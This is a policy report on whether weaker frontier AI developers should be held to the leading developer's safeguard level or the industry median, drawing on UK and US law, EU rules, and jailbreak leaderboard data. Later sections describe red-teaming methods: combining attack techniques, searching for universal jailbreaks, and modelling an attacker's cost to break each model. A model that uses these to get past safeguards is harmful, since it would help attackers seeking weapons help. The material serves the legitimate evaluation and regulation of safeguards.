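# Leading developer or industry median: setting the safeguard benchmark for frontier AI developers that lag

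## The choice of benchmark and why it matters

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safeguards are the measures they use to stop people from misusing or stealing a model, and to stop the model itself from acting harmfully. These safeguards vary widely between developers, even for models of about the same ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. A safeguard benchmark is the level of protection that a regulator, auditor, court or customer expects from a developer. The dispute is over whether to base that level on the leading developer or the industry median.

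Suppose developers A and B sell models of similar ability. Developer A runs a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests, reasoning or outputs for dangerous content and blocks or reroutes them. It also has strong weight security, meaning that it protects the model's trained parameters (the "weights") against outsiders and its own staff. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer. Developer B trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and does little else. B is the lagging developer because its safeguards are weaker. Whether B does enough depends on whether it has to match A, the industry median, or something between the two.

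A's extra layers are there to catch what the others miss. An earlier update to the same survey, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), describes how developers stack safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards, because every layer has gaps. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger protections to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. They called this a precaution. When one firm takes a precaution voluntarily, people will soon ask whether its competitors should be required to take it too.

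### Three benchmarks

Three candidates cover most of the ground:

- The leading-developer benchmark puts the requirement at the strongest safeguard any frontier developer has deployed.
- The average-of-best benchmark puts it at the average performance of a defined top group.
- The median benchmark puts it at what the middle developer in the industry does.

The choice of benchmark can greatly change how far a developer falls short. In a hypothetical industry, seven developers' safeguards block 98, 96, 91, 70, 55, 40 and 20 percent of a standard set of attacks. The leading-developer benchmark is then 98, the average of the best three is 95, and the median is 70. A developer at 55 falls short by 43, 40 or 15 points, respectively. The first two benchmarks are nearly the same here, and the median is much lower. If the second and third developers scored 75 and 70 instead, the average of the best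 three would drop to 81, well below the leader's 98.

All three benchmarks measure a developer against its competitors, so if the whole industry protects its models badly, B can match the leader and still be dangerous. The benchmarks can also be too strict, since a leader might spend heavily on a safeguard that removes hardly any risk. It therefore helps to have a test based on risk rather than on what competitors do, and British safety law has long had one.

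### What "reasonably practicable" means

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a death in a mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure unless that was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the wall had looked sound, and that supporting this road would mean supporting every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal did not accept this argument. It held that the Board had to ask which roads needed support, and the Board had never made that comparison.

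Lord Justice Asquith described placing the amount of risk on one side of a pair of scales and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner escapes the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must make this comparison before the accident.

The British test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Let *B* be the value of the harm a measure would prevent and *C* its cost. An ordinary analyst recommends the measure when *C* is less than *B*. Under the British test, the firm must take the measure unless *C* is greater than *k* × *B*, where *k* is some number above one. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two easy cases. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees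 is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people plainly is not. "ALARP" stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to the British test.

Nobody has a formula for *k*. HSE judges it case by case, with *k* rising as the risk rises, though its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. By these rules, a measure that prevents £1m of expected harm to the public is compulsory if it costs up to £2m when the risk is low, or up to £10m when it is high.

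Several writers want to apply the test to AI. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised the European Commission's draft, which would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risk "as far as possible". It warned that a vague "state of the art", tied to no principle, would end up determining how much risk society bears, and it preferred an open weighing of costs and benefits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the idea to frontier models, where the severity of harm looks infinite if a deployment carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe. The paper presents ALARP as a way to ease this problem, because a developer may stop reducing risk once the costs of going further would grossly outweigh the benefits.

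That argument seems too quick, because if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is ever disproportionate, and the test would demand everything, including not deploying. The test works only if someone can put a bounded estimate on how much risk a given classifier or access control removes, and for the worst misuse such estimates are very rough. Their roughness is probably the best reason to look at competitors at all. If one developer runs a classifier on a product it continues to sell, a competitor can hardly say that doing so is technically impossible, and will struggle to say that it is ruinous.

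### Good practice by whose standard?

HSE inspectors do not redo the sum in every factory either. In most cases they compare a firm with "relevant good practice", which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines as the standards for controlling a risk that HSE itself has judged and recognised as satisfying the law. These may be official codes, the publications of standards bodies, guidance from a trade federation, or even an unwritten practice if a sector has firmly established it. A firm that wants to do something else has to show that its own way controls the risk at least as well. (The guidance is old. HSE (2025) has it under review, but does not intend to change the principles of the wider framework on tolerable risk.)

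HSE's guidance at first seems to favour the median. It rejects as a fallacy the idea that a high standard becomes compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. Those employers may want to be the best at everything, or may have made an agreement with their staff. Inspectors should not enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. HSE uses a separate term, "best practice", for standards above the legal minimum.

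But the same guidance also supports A in several ways. Where a technology is so new that no good practice exists, a firm has to work from first principles and take any further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. Where a single event could harm large numbers of people, following good practice may not be enough, and the firm must ask what else would reduce the risk. HSE also holds new plant to current standards more firmly than old plant, and suggests that designers compare their work with the safety levels of "best practice" designs. A frontier model is much more like new plant with a potential for mass harm than like an ageing factory.

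The British test therefore narrows the choice of benchmark but does not settle it. A firm does not automatically have to match the high standard of a few others, though following common practice does not automatically excuse it either. In British workplaces, HSE decides which practice counts after consulting employers, unions and professional bodies. Where no authority has done this for misuse classifiers or weight security, whoever sets the benchmark has to choose which firms' practice counts.

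Courts have faced a similar choice. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned knitting workers who said that factory noise had damaged their hearing. A 1972 official code set the limit at 90 decibels over a working day, and the claims were about exposure between 85 and 90. The court held, by three to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, and so had no liability before 1 January 1990. Two larger employers understood by early 1983 that noise below the limit would injure some of their workers, so they were potentially liable from the start of 1985, after being allowed two years to act.

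Two points carry over to AI, at least by analogy. First, Lord Mance, in the lead judgment, called respectable general practice "no more than a factor" to be weighed, and Lord Dyson said that even an official code can stop being a defence if industry lobbying has lowered its standard, everyone concerned has grown apathetic, or the science has moved on. Second, a firm's duty depends partly on what it knows. A developer whose own tests suggest that its model could help with a biological weapon is in the position of the two larger employers, and would find it hard to defend itself by pointing to the industry median.

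O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, objected that the decision treats an employer who finds out more about the risks more harshly than one who does nothing. O'Leary had been one of the barristers for Mrs Baker, who lost the case, but the objection is fair. It would be stronger in AI, where the developer runs many of the tests that reveal the danger. A benchmark tied to knowledge therefore needs a separate duty to test.

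The case also left some doubt about gross disproportion. The court below had said that cost must at least "substantially" outweigh risk before an employer could decline a precaution, and Lord Mance called that an unjustified gloss on the statute. The decision did not depend on his remark, and HSE's published guidance still uses the stricter term, "gross disproportion". Anyone who applies the test to AI should still say which version they mean, because an expensive safeguard could be required with a *k* of 10 but not with a *k* barely above one.

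### The weakest-link argument

The usual argument for caring about B's safeguards, even if A has protected its own model well, is that attackers can switch models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests models' defences, makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), after finding that the cost of breaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Someone whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so the public's safety depends on the least protected model within reach. Similarly, a thief who wants a model of a certain ability will target the worst-guarded copy.

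In the simplest version of the argument, an attacker who can use any of several models for the same dangerous task pays only what it costs to break the cheapest one. If three equally capable models cost $100, $5,000 and $20,000 to break, doubling the cost of breaking the best-protected model still leaves the attacker paying $100. Raising the cost of breaking the least-protected model to $5,000 makes the attack fifty times as expensive. Raising it to $20,000 adds nothing more if the middle model can still be broken for $5,000.

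This argument is somewhat weaker in practice because real attackers do not know in advance which model's safeguards are easiest to break. As FAR.AI notes, a person who has to try one model after another may give up, or may make enough noise for security staff to notice, so each well-protected model they try still provides some protection. The argument also applies only to models capable enough for the attacker's purpose. It has an awkward consequence when one of those models is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it, because the developer cannot stop users from removing its safeguards.

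The bigger limit of the weakest-link argument is that it doesn't establish how high the bar should be. It is a good reason to focus on laggards before leaders and to hold every capable developer to a common bar, because one developer with weak safeguards undermines the protection provided by the rest. But it supports a common bar of $5,000 as well as one of $50,000. The conclusion that B must match A requires further premises about how much harm the extra protection would prevent and what it would cost B to provide. FAR.AI supplies some of these separately. It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, that peers already run defences against each class, and that reasonable investment would have closed the gap. Its proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards rests on those claims about feasibility, so anyone who doubts them can accept the weakest-link argument and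 still prefer a lower bar.

### Who applies the benchmark

The right benchmark may also depend on who enforces it against B. A regulator writes a rule in advance for every firm and can punish those that miss it, so it needs a benchmark that firms can identify beforehand and meet. A court judges one firm after something has gone wrong. If it follows the majority in *Baker*, it asks what was reasonable given the knowledge and standards of the time, and a safeguard that A deployed a month before the accident may count for little.

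An auditor needs a benchmark it can check, such as a published standard or the developer's own safety framework, which sets out how the developer tests for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The leader's practice makes a poor audit criterion if the leader keeps the details secret. A buyer has the most freedom in choosing a benchmark. A government department can insist on the best protection on the market without proving that every firm could supply it, because B risks only losing the contract. B could therefore properly satisfy a court and also properly fail a tender. FAR.AI suggests public procurement as one use for its standard.

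Anyone applying the benchmark has several decisions to make, in roughly this order. Existing law comes first, since it may already settle part of the question. Next comes the size of the gap between developers in misuse safeguards and weight security, because the choice between leader and median hardly matters if the two are close. The third step is to choose the statistic and the peer set (the developers included in calculating it), which US pollution regulators have long experience of doing, and to decide whether to compare single safeguards or whole developers. Adjustments follow for the model's capability, the cost to a smaller firm, and whether a laggard can obtain the leaders' methods at all. Open-weight developers and Chinese developers come last because they are the hardest cases for whatever rule the earlier decisions have produced.

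## What the rules now in force ask of a lagging developer

None of the main rules for frontier developers explicitly requires a laggard to match the leader or allows it to keep up only with the median. The European Union comes closest to requiring a match with the leader, mainly in its model testing requirements. American state laws mostly hold a developer to its own published promises. Britain has no statute on the subject, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with standards due in January 2027. Negligence law also applies, and under it a court can find a whole industry careless.

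### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how in a chapter on safety and security that independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, even for signatories.

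The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" is a step above that, at "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". Both standards are probably higher than the median benchmark, since developers can agree that a method is best without using it.

The Code requires state-of-the-art methods mostly for measurement. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate a model's capabilities, to model and estimate its risks, and to test whether its safeguards work. The safeguards need only be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" from attacks such as jailbreaks (techniques that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). A recital, which guides interpretation, narrows this difference. In it, signatories recognise that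 appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

The Code does not expressly require Developer B, which relies on refusal training, to run a misuse classifier, because it lists filtering inputs and outputs only as an example of a safeguard. But B has to test its safeguards against attack with state-of-the-art techniques. It may release the model only after determining that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case users get around the safeguards. If skilled testers defeat B's refusals within hours, B will have trouble justifying a release. The Code therefore gives B a reason to move towards A's level of protection, even though it doesn't mention competitors' safeguards. The weakness is that B writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them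 to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The European Commission's Code defines weight security by the attackers a developer must withstand, so B cannot excuse poor security by pointing to its competitors. Every signatory must protect against insiders and against outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. An appendix lists measures, from encrypting stored weights to background checks on staff, and a signatory that skips one must achieve the same objective another way. However, the Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so a developer far enough behind in capability may have no security duties under it.

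### Who decides what is state of the art

The definition is of little use to B unless someone can tell it which methods currently qualify. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that acceptance by developers cannot be the test, because the Code defines best practice by what developers accept and places the state of the art beyond that. On this view, anyone, including a university, can advance the state of the art if the evidence holds up under peer review, independent replication or structured expert judgement. The AI Office would then consider whether developers can feasibly adopt the measure, whether its effectiveness justifies the burden, and whether outsiders can verify it.

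This reading fits the text well, but it makes the state of the art slightly different from the leading-developer benchmark. A university could advance the state of the art with a method that no company has deployed yet, and A's secret classifier might not count until outsiders can check how well it works. Cost matters under the second criterion, though more burdensome measures would be acceptable under the memo where risks are high or uncertain.

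The Future Society also wants the AI Office to keep a register of measures that currently qualify, with restricted access to sensitive details. Without one, B might not learn that it had misjudged the state of the art until after a dispute. B has some freedom in how it complies, because a recital in the Code treats an alternative as an advance in the state of the art if it achieves equal or better results more efficiently.

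### "Similarly safe" models and small firms

One provision of the Code lets a developer treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer is exempt from several duties, notably having it evaluated by independent outsiders.

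A lagging developer almost certainly can't use this provision to rely on a better-protected competitor's risk assessment. It would need enough information about the competitor's model, including access to the weights, to carry out the full assessment itself, and the competitor is unlikely to grant that access. The lagging developer's weaker safeguards would probably also fail the third condition. The provision is more useful to a developer that releases a smaller version of its own earlier model.

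A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. This may be a loophole, but it seems a small one, because the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the older model's risks are unacceptable, and a new frontier model would normally score too high to qualify.

The Code mainly eases paperwork and organisational requirements for small firms, but does not set a lower standard for their safeguards. These firms can give less detail in their reports, put one board member in charge of risk oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

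### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The major Chinese developers are not on the list either. All of these companies must still comply with the AI Act if they offer general-purpose AI models in the EU.

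The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

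In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents.

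These steps are still far from a ruling that a developer's safeguards fell short of the state of the art, so nobody knows how strictly the AI Office will read that term. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check them. Such checks are especially important for a lagging developer, which has the most reason to overstate its safeguards.

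### State laws and the developer's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes these as companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework. The requirement on competitors' practice is mild, since the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", in the words of the bill digest on CalMatters' website.

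A duty to describe an approach to a practice is much weaker than a duty to adopt it. A consensus practice is one that much of the industry supports, so a safeguard that only A uses would hardly count. If SB 53 sets a benchmark based on competitors at all, that benchmark is closer to the industry median than to the leading developer.

The law is stricter about the developer's own commitments. Once B has published a framework, it must comply with it, and the Attorney General enforces civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), which can reach $1 million per violation. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, presented it as making voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

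This gives developers an incentive to promise less. If A promises a classifier and then lets it lapse, A breaks the law, but B, which promised only refusal training, can lawfully operate without one. B can even weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication still has some value, because customers and courts can compare B's promises with A's.

New York's RAISE Act started out tougher than California's SB 53. The bill that the legislature passed required developers to use reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, favored that approach because it would give people recourse against companies that fail to protect them. A court deciding what was "reasonable" could have looked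 at A's safeguards. The final law is closer to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes both laws as requiring developers to disclose basic due diligence. RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 53 and RAISE leave outside assessment optional. An auditor may well catch B breaking the commitments in its own framework, but the audit will not make B commit to more unless the audit criteria go beyond that framework.

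CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. The laws that passed still require more of a developer that had published nothing, since the more careful companies were the first to publish frameworks. But the legislatures mostly adopted the leaders' documentation practices without requiring their level of protection. As a remedy, ARI suggests that federal agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, based on the industry's best practices.

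### Standards still to come in Washington and London

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

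The standards may be low. A minimum that six companies accept voluntarily is unlikely to be far above what the weakest of them can already do, and "internal controls" could mean management procedures more than classifiers or weight security. The standards could still matter, because the new auditors will need criteria to audit against. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes another voluntary text from the White House and leading developers, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as a path toward a standard for self-regulation.

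Britain's AI Security Institute is a capable testing body, but it has no enforcement powers. It depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In October the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices it considers most urgent and offered to develop them with the industry. The institute said it did not wish to impose requirements, though it hopes the results could later inform formal technical standards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what British law lacks, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop a developer.

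For now, B can ignore the institute's work without breaking any law. That could change if Parliament gave a regulator HSE's power to recognise good practice. The institute would already have done much of the technical work.

### Negligence and *The T.J. Hooper*

If no statute settles the matter, an injured person can sue B for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The American case closest to the choice between leader and median is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had done no worse than most of the trade.

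The owner still lost in the federal appeals court in New York. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but held that custom is never strictly the measure, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must decide in the end what prudence requires. Where some firms had thought a device necessary, a court could say "that they were right, and the others too slack".

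The case supports something narrower than the leading-developer benchmark, despite that last remark. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, the danger was obvious, and the one line that supplied them helped to show that the precaution was practical. B could reply that A's classifier is expensive or blocks too many legitimate users, and a court would have to weigh that. But B could not settle the matter by showing that most developers have no classifier either. This is harsher than *Baker*, though the employers in that case could rely on an official code, while the tug owner had only trade custom.

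Epstein, in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992), argued that courts should give custom more weight, especially where the two sides have a contract and can bargain over precautions. Tug and barge owners could bargain in this way. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no contract with the developer, so even this defence of custom would give B little help.

Legal scholars disagree about how far negligence will reach AI developers. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), warn that developers who do not use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. They also find considerable uncertainty about how courts will treat harm caused by third parties who misuse a model. Choi, in *AI Malpractice* (2024), considers whether AI developers should be judged as doctors are, largely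 by the customs of their profession. That rule would bring the legal standard much closer to the industry median. For the near term, Choi prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also favours strict liability for the most dangerous cases. If courts adopted strict liability, they would not need to choose between the leading developer and the median as a benchmark.

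B also has a defence that would not have helped the tug owner. A claimant normally has to show that the missing safeguard made a difference, and B can argue that the attacker would have switched to another poorly protected model. The weakest-link argument that gives regulators a reason to raise every laggard's safeguards could therefore help each laggard avoid paying damages.

| Rule | Benchmark implied | Who is covered | What happens to a laggard |
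|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | State of the art for testing; "appropriate" safeguards, often meaning the state of the art; a fixed attacker for weight security | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code binds only signatories | Information requests, evaluation, market restriction or recall, and fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework, with a weak reference to industry consensus | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Penalties of up to $1 million for breaking its own promises, but none for promising little |
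| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Mainly the developer's own framework | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Mainly the developer's own framework, with outside audit | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | A common minimum, due January 31, 2027 | Six companies that agreed to its deadlines | Outside auditors, but no legal penalty under the Accord itself |
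| UK AI Security Institute's work | Emerging best practice | Developers that choose to cooperate | No legal consequence |
| US negligence law | Reasonable care, with custom as evidence only | Any developer that a claimant can sue | Damages, if the claimant proves that the missing safeguard made a difference |

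## How far apart developers' misuse safeguards are

The gap is very large in what is probably the most careful public comparison so far. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against four flagship models. None worked reliably against Anthropic's or OpenAI's model, while hundreds worked against each of the Google DeepMind and xAI models. Later tests, which used newer models and other methods, mostly show smaller gaps, and a few rank the developers differently.

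### What developers say they run

Anthropic has used Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI put several layers of defence around ChatGPT Agent two months later. Both companies also have programmes that give vetted biologists or security researchers help that the public models refuse. Developers also monitor accounts. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC7 San Francisco, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

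*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's test, recommends further layers of defence, based partly on those that frontier developers have described publicly and already run. One is a monitor that reads the model's hidden reasoning, which may show signs of a harmful answer before the answer appears. Another is a probe trained on the model's internal activity, which can be harder to evade than a text-only filter.

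Lagging developers disclose less about their safeguards. xAI has said it filters for abuse related to biological and chemical weapons, but a "filter" could be anything from a list of banned words to a well-trained classifier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, lists Meta and xAI among the companies that have published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though some of these frameworks lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

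A regulator can't judge from any of this how well the safeguards work. Developer B could describe its classifier in the same words as Developer A and still have one that a determined user could bypass in an afternoon. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. The obvious approach is to run the same attacks on every model and count how many succeed.

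### FAR.AI's test

FAR.AI did this through the same programming interfaces (APIs) that the developers' customers use. It collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. It used a computer to choose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500.

The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Half were technical questions that two outside experts had reviewed, and half were plainly malicious. To avoid running every attack on every request, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked at least half the time. It tried these on 24 more requests, then ran the ones that again worked at least half the time on the full 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's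 72 requests counted as a universal jailbreak, meaning one that an attacker can reuse for most requests of that kind.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Headline cost of finding one | Modelled cost to an attacker, outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 | Above $14,200 |
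| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 | Above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |

Expertise helped a great deal against the two weaker models, even though the expert had not tuned the attacks to a particular model. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%.

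The gap also appears to extend beyond a single release. The previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either, and random search found more in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

Biology seems to be an exception, because random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four flagships. Expert-guided search found ten for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. xAI may have concentrated on the most feared kind of misuse, but the automated graders that scored the answers were least reliable in biology. FAR.AI's staff read 600 responses and found that the graders had missed 33% of the successful biology attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count. The absence of biology jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that Grok and Gemini are safe in that domain.

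The clean results for Anthropic and OpenAI are more reliable. The staff read 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both older than the models in the table, and found no successful attack that the graders had missed. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe responses.

### What the dollar figures mean

The headline cost is an average: what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5 this works out at roughly $3,700 for 63 jailbreaks. But a real attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be close copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries attacks one at a time, screens each cheaply, tests the promising ones on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that passes. Roughly:

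cost = price per attempt × number of attacks tried × attempts per attack

The estimate rises if the successful attacks are near-duplicates, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. It also depends on whether the attacker uses the cheap screening. Without it, the attacker would pay $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This formula gives an infinite cost when no attack succeeds, so FAR.AI calculated the cost as if about three had. It chose three because, at 95% confidence, zero observed successes are compatible with an expected number of up to about three. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound that depends on how many attacks the team ran. The test result would be consistent with a true cost of $20,000 or $2 million to break Claude Fable 5 this way.

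This affects FAR.AI's claim that costs varied more than a hundredfold, which compares an average for the weak models with a lower bound for the strong ones. If we use the second method for all four models, the cost for the strong models in the middle domain is at least 87 times that for Grok 4.5 and at least 36 times that for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gaps are still very large, and the order of the models stayed the same under every assumption the team varied. The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the headline method, at $24 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but its most expensive outside biology by the second.

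The figures cover only API fees, not the attacker's time or the chance of an account ban, and they assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks.

A more serious omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt after seeing how the model responds. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Adaptive attacks cost more to run, but they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The test may therefore overstate how much developers' safeguards differ against a skilled and patient attacker.

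The leaders' advantage in FAR.AI's five domains may not extend to every kind of misuse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging critical infrastructure. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that all four refused at first but, in under 12 hours per platform, supplied information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack. Four tests across two scenarios are too few to rank the developers.

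### Results since July

Developers have since released successors to all four models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, has results for several of them. Its chemical and biological tests measure how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological ones succeeded. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

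A gap of two to four times is much smaller than the one FAR.AI found between the same two companies. Google may have improved its safeguards, or the tests may measure different things, since FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked across most of a domain. Low success rates also add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one chemical success after about 12 tries on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A determined person could make that many attempts on either model unless the developer noticed the failures and closed the account.

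Gray Swan also pays people to attack models whose names are hidden. In its November contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

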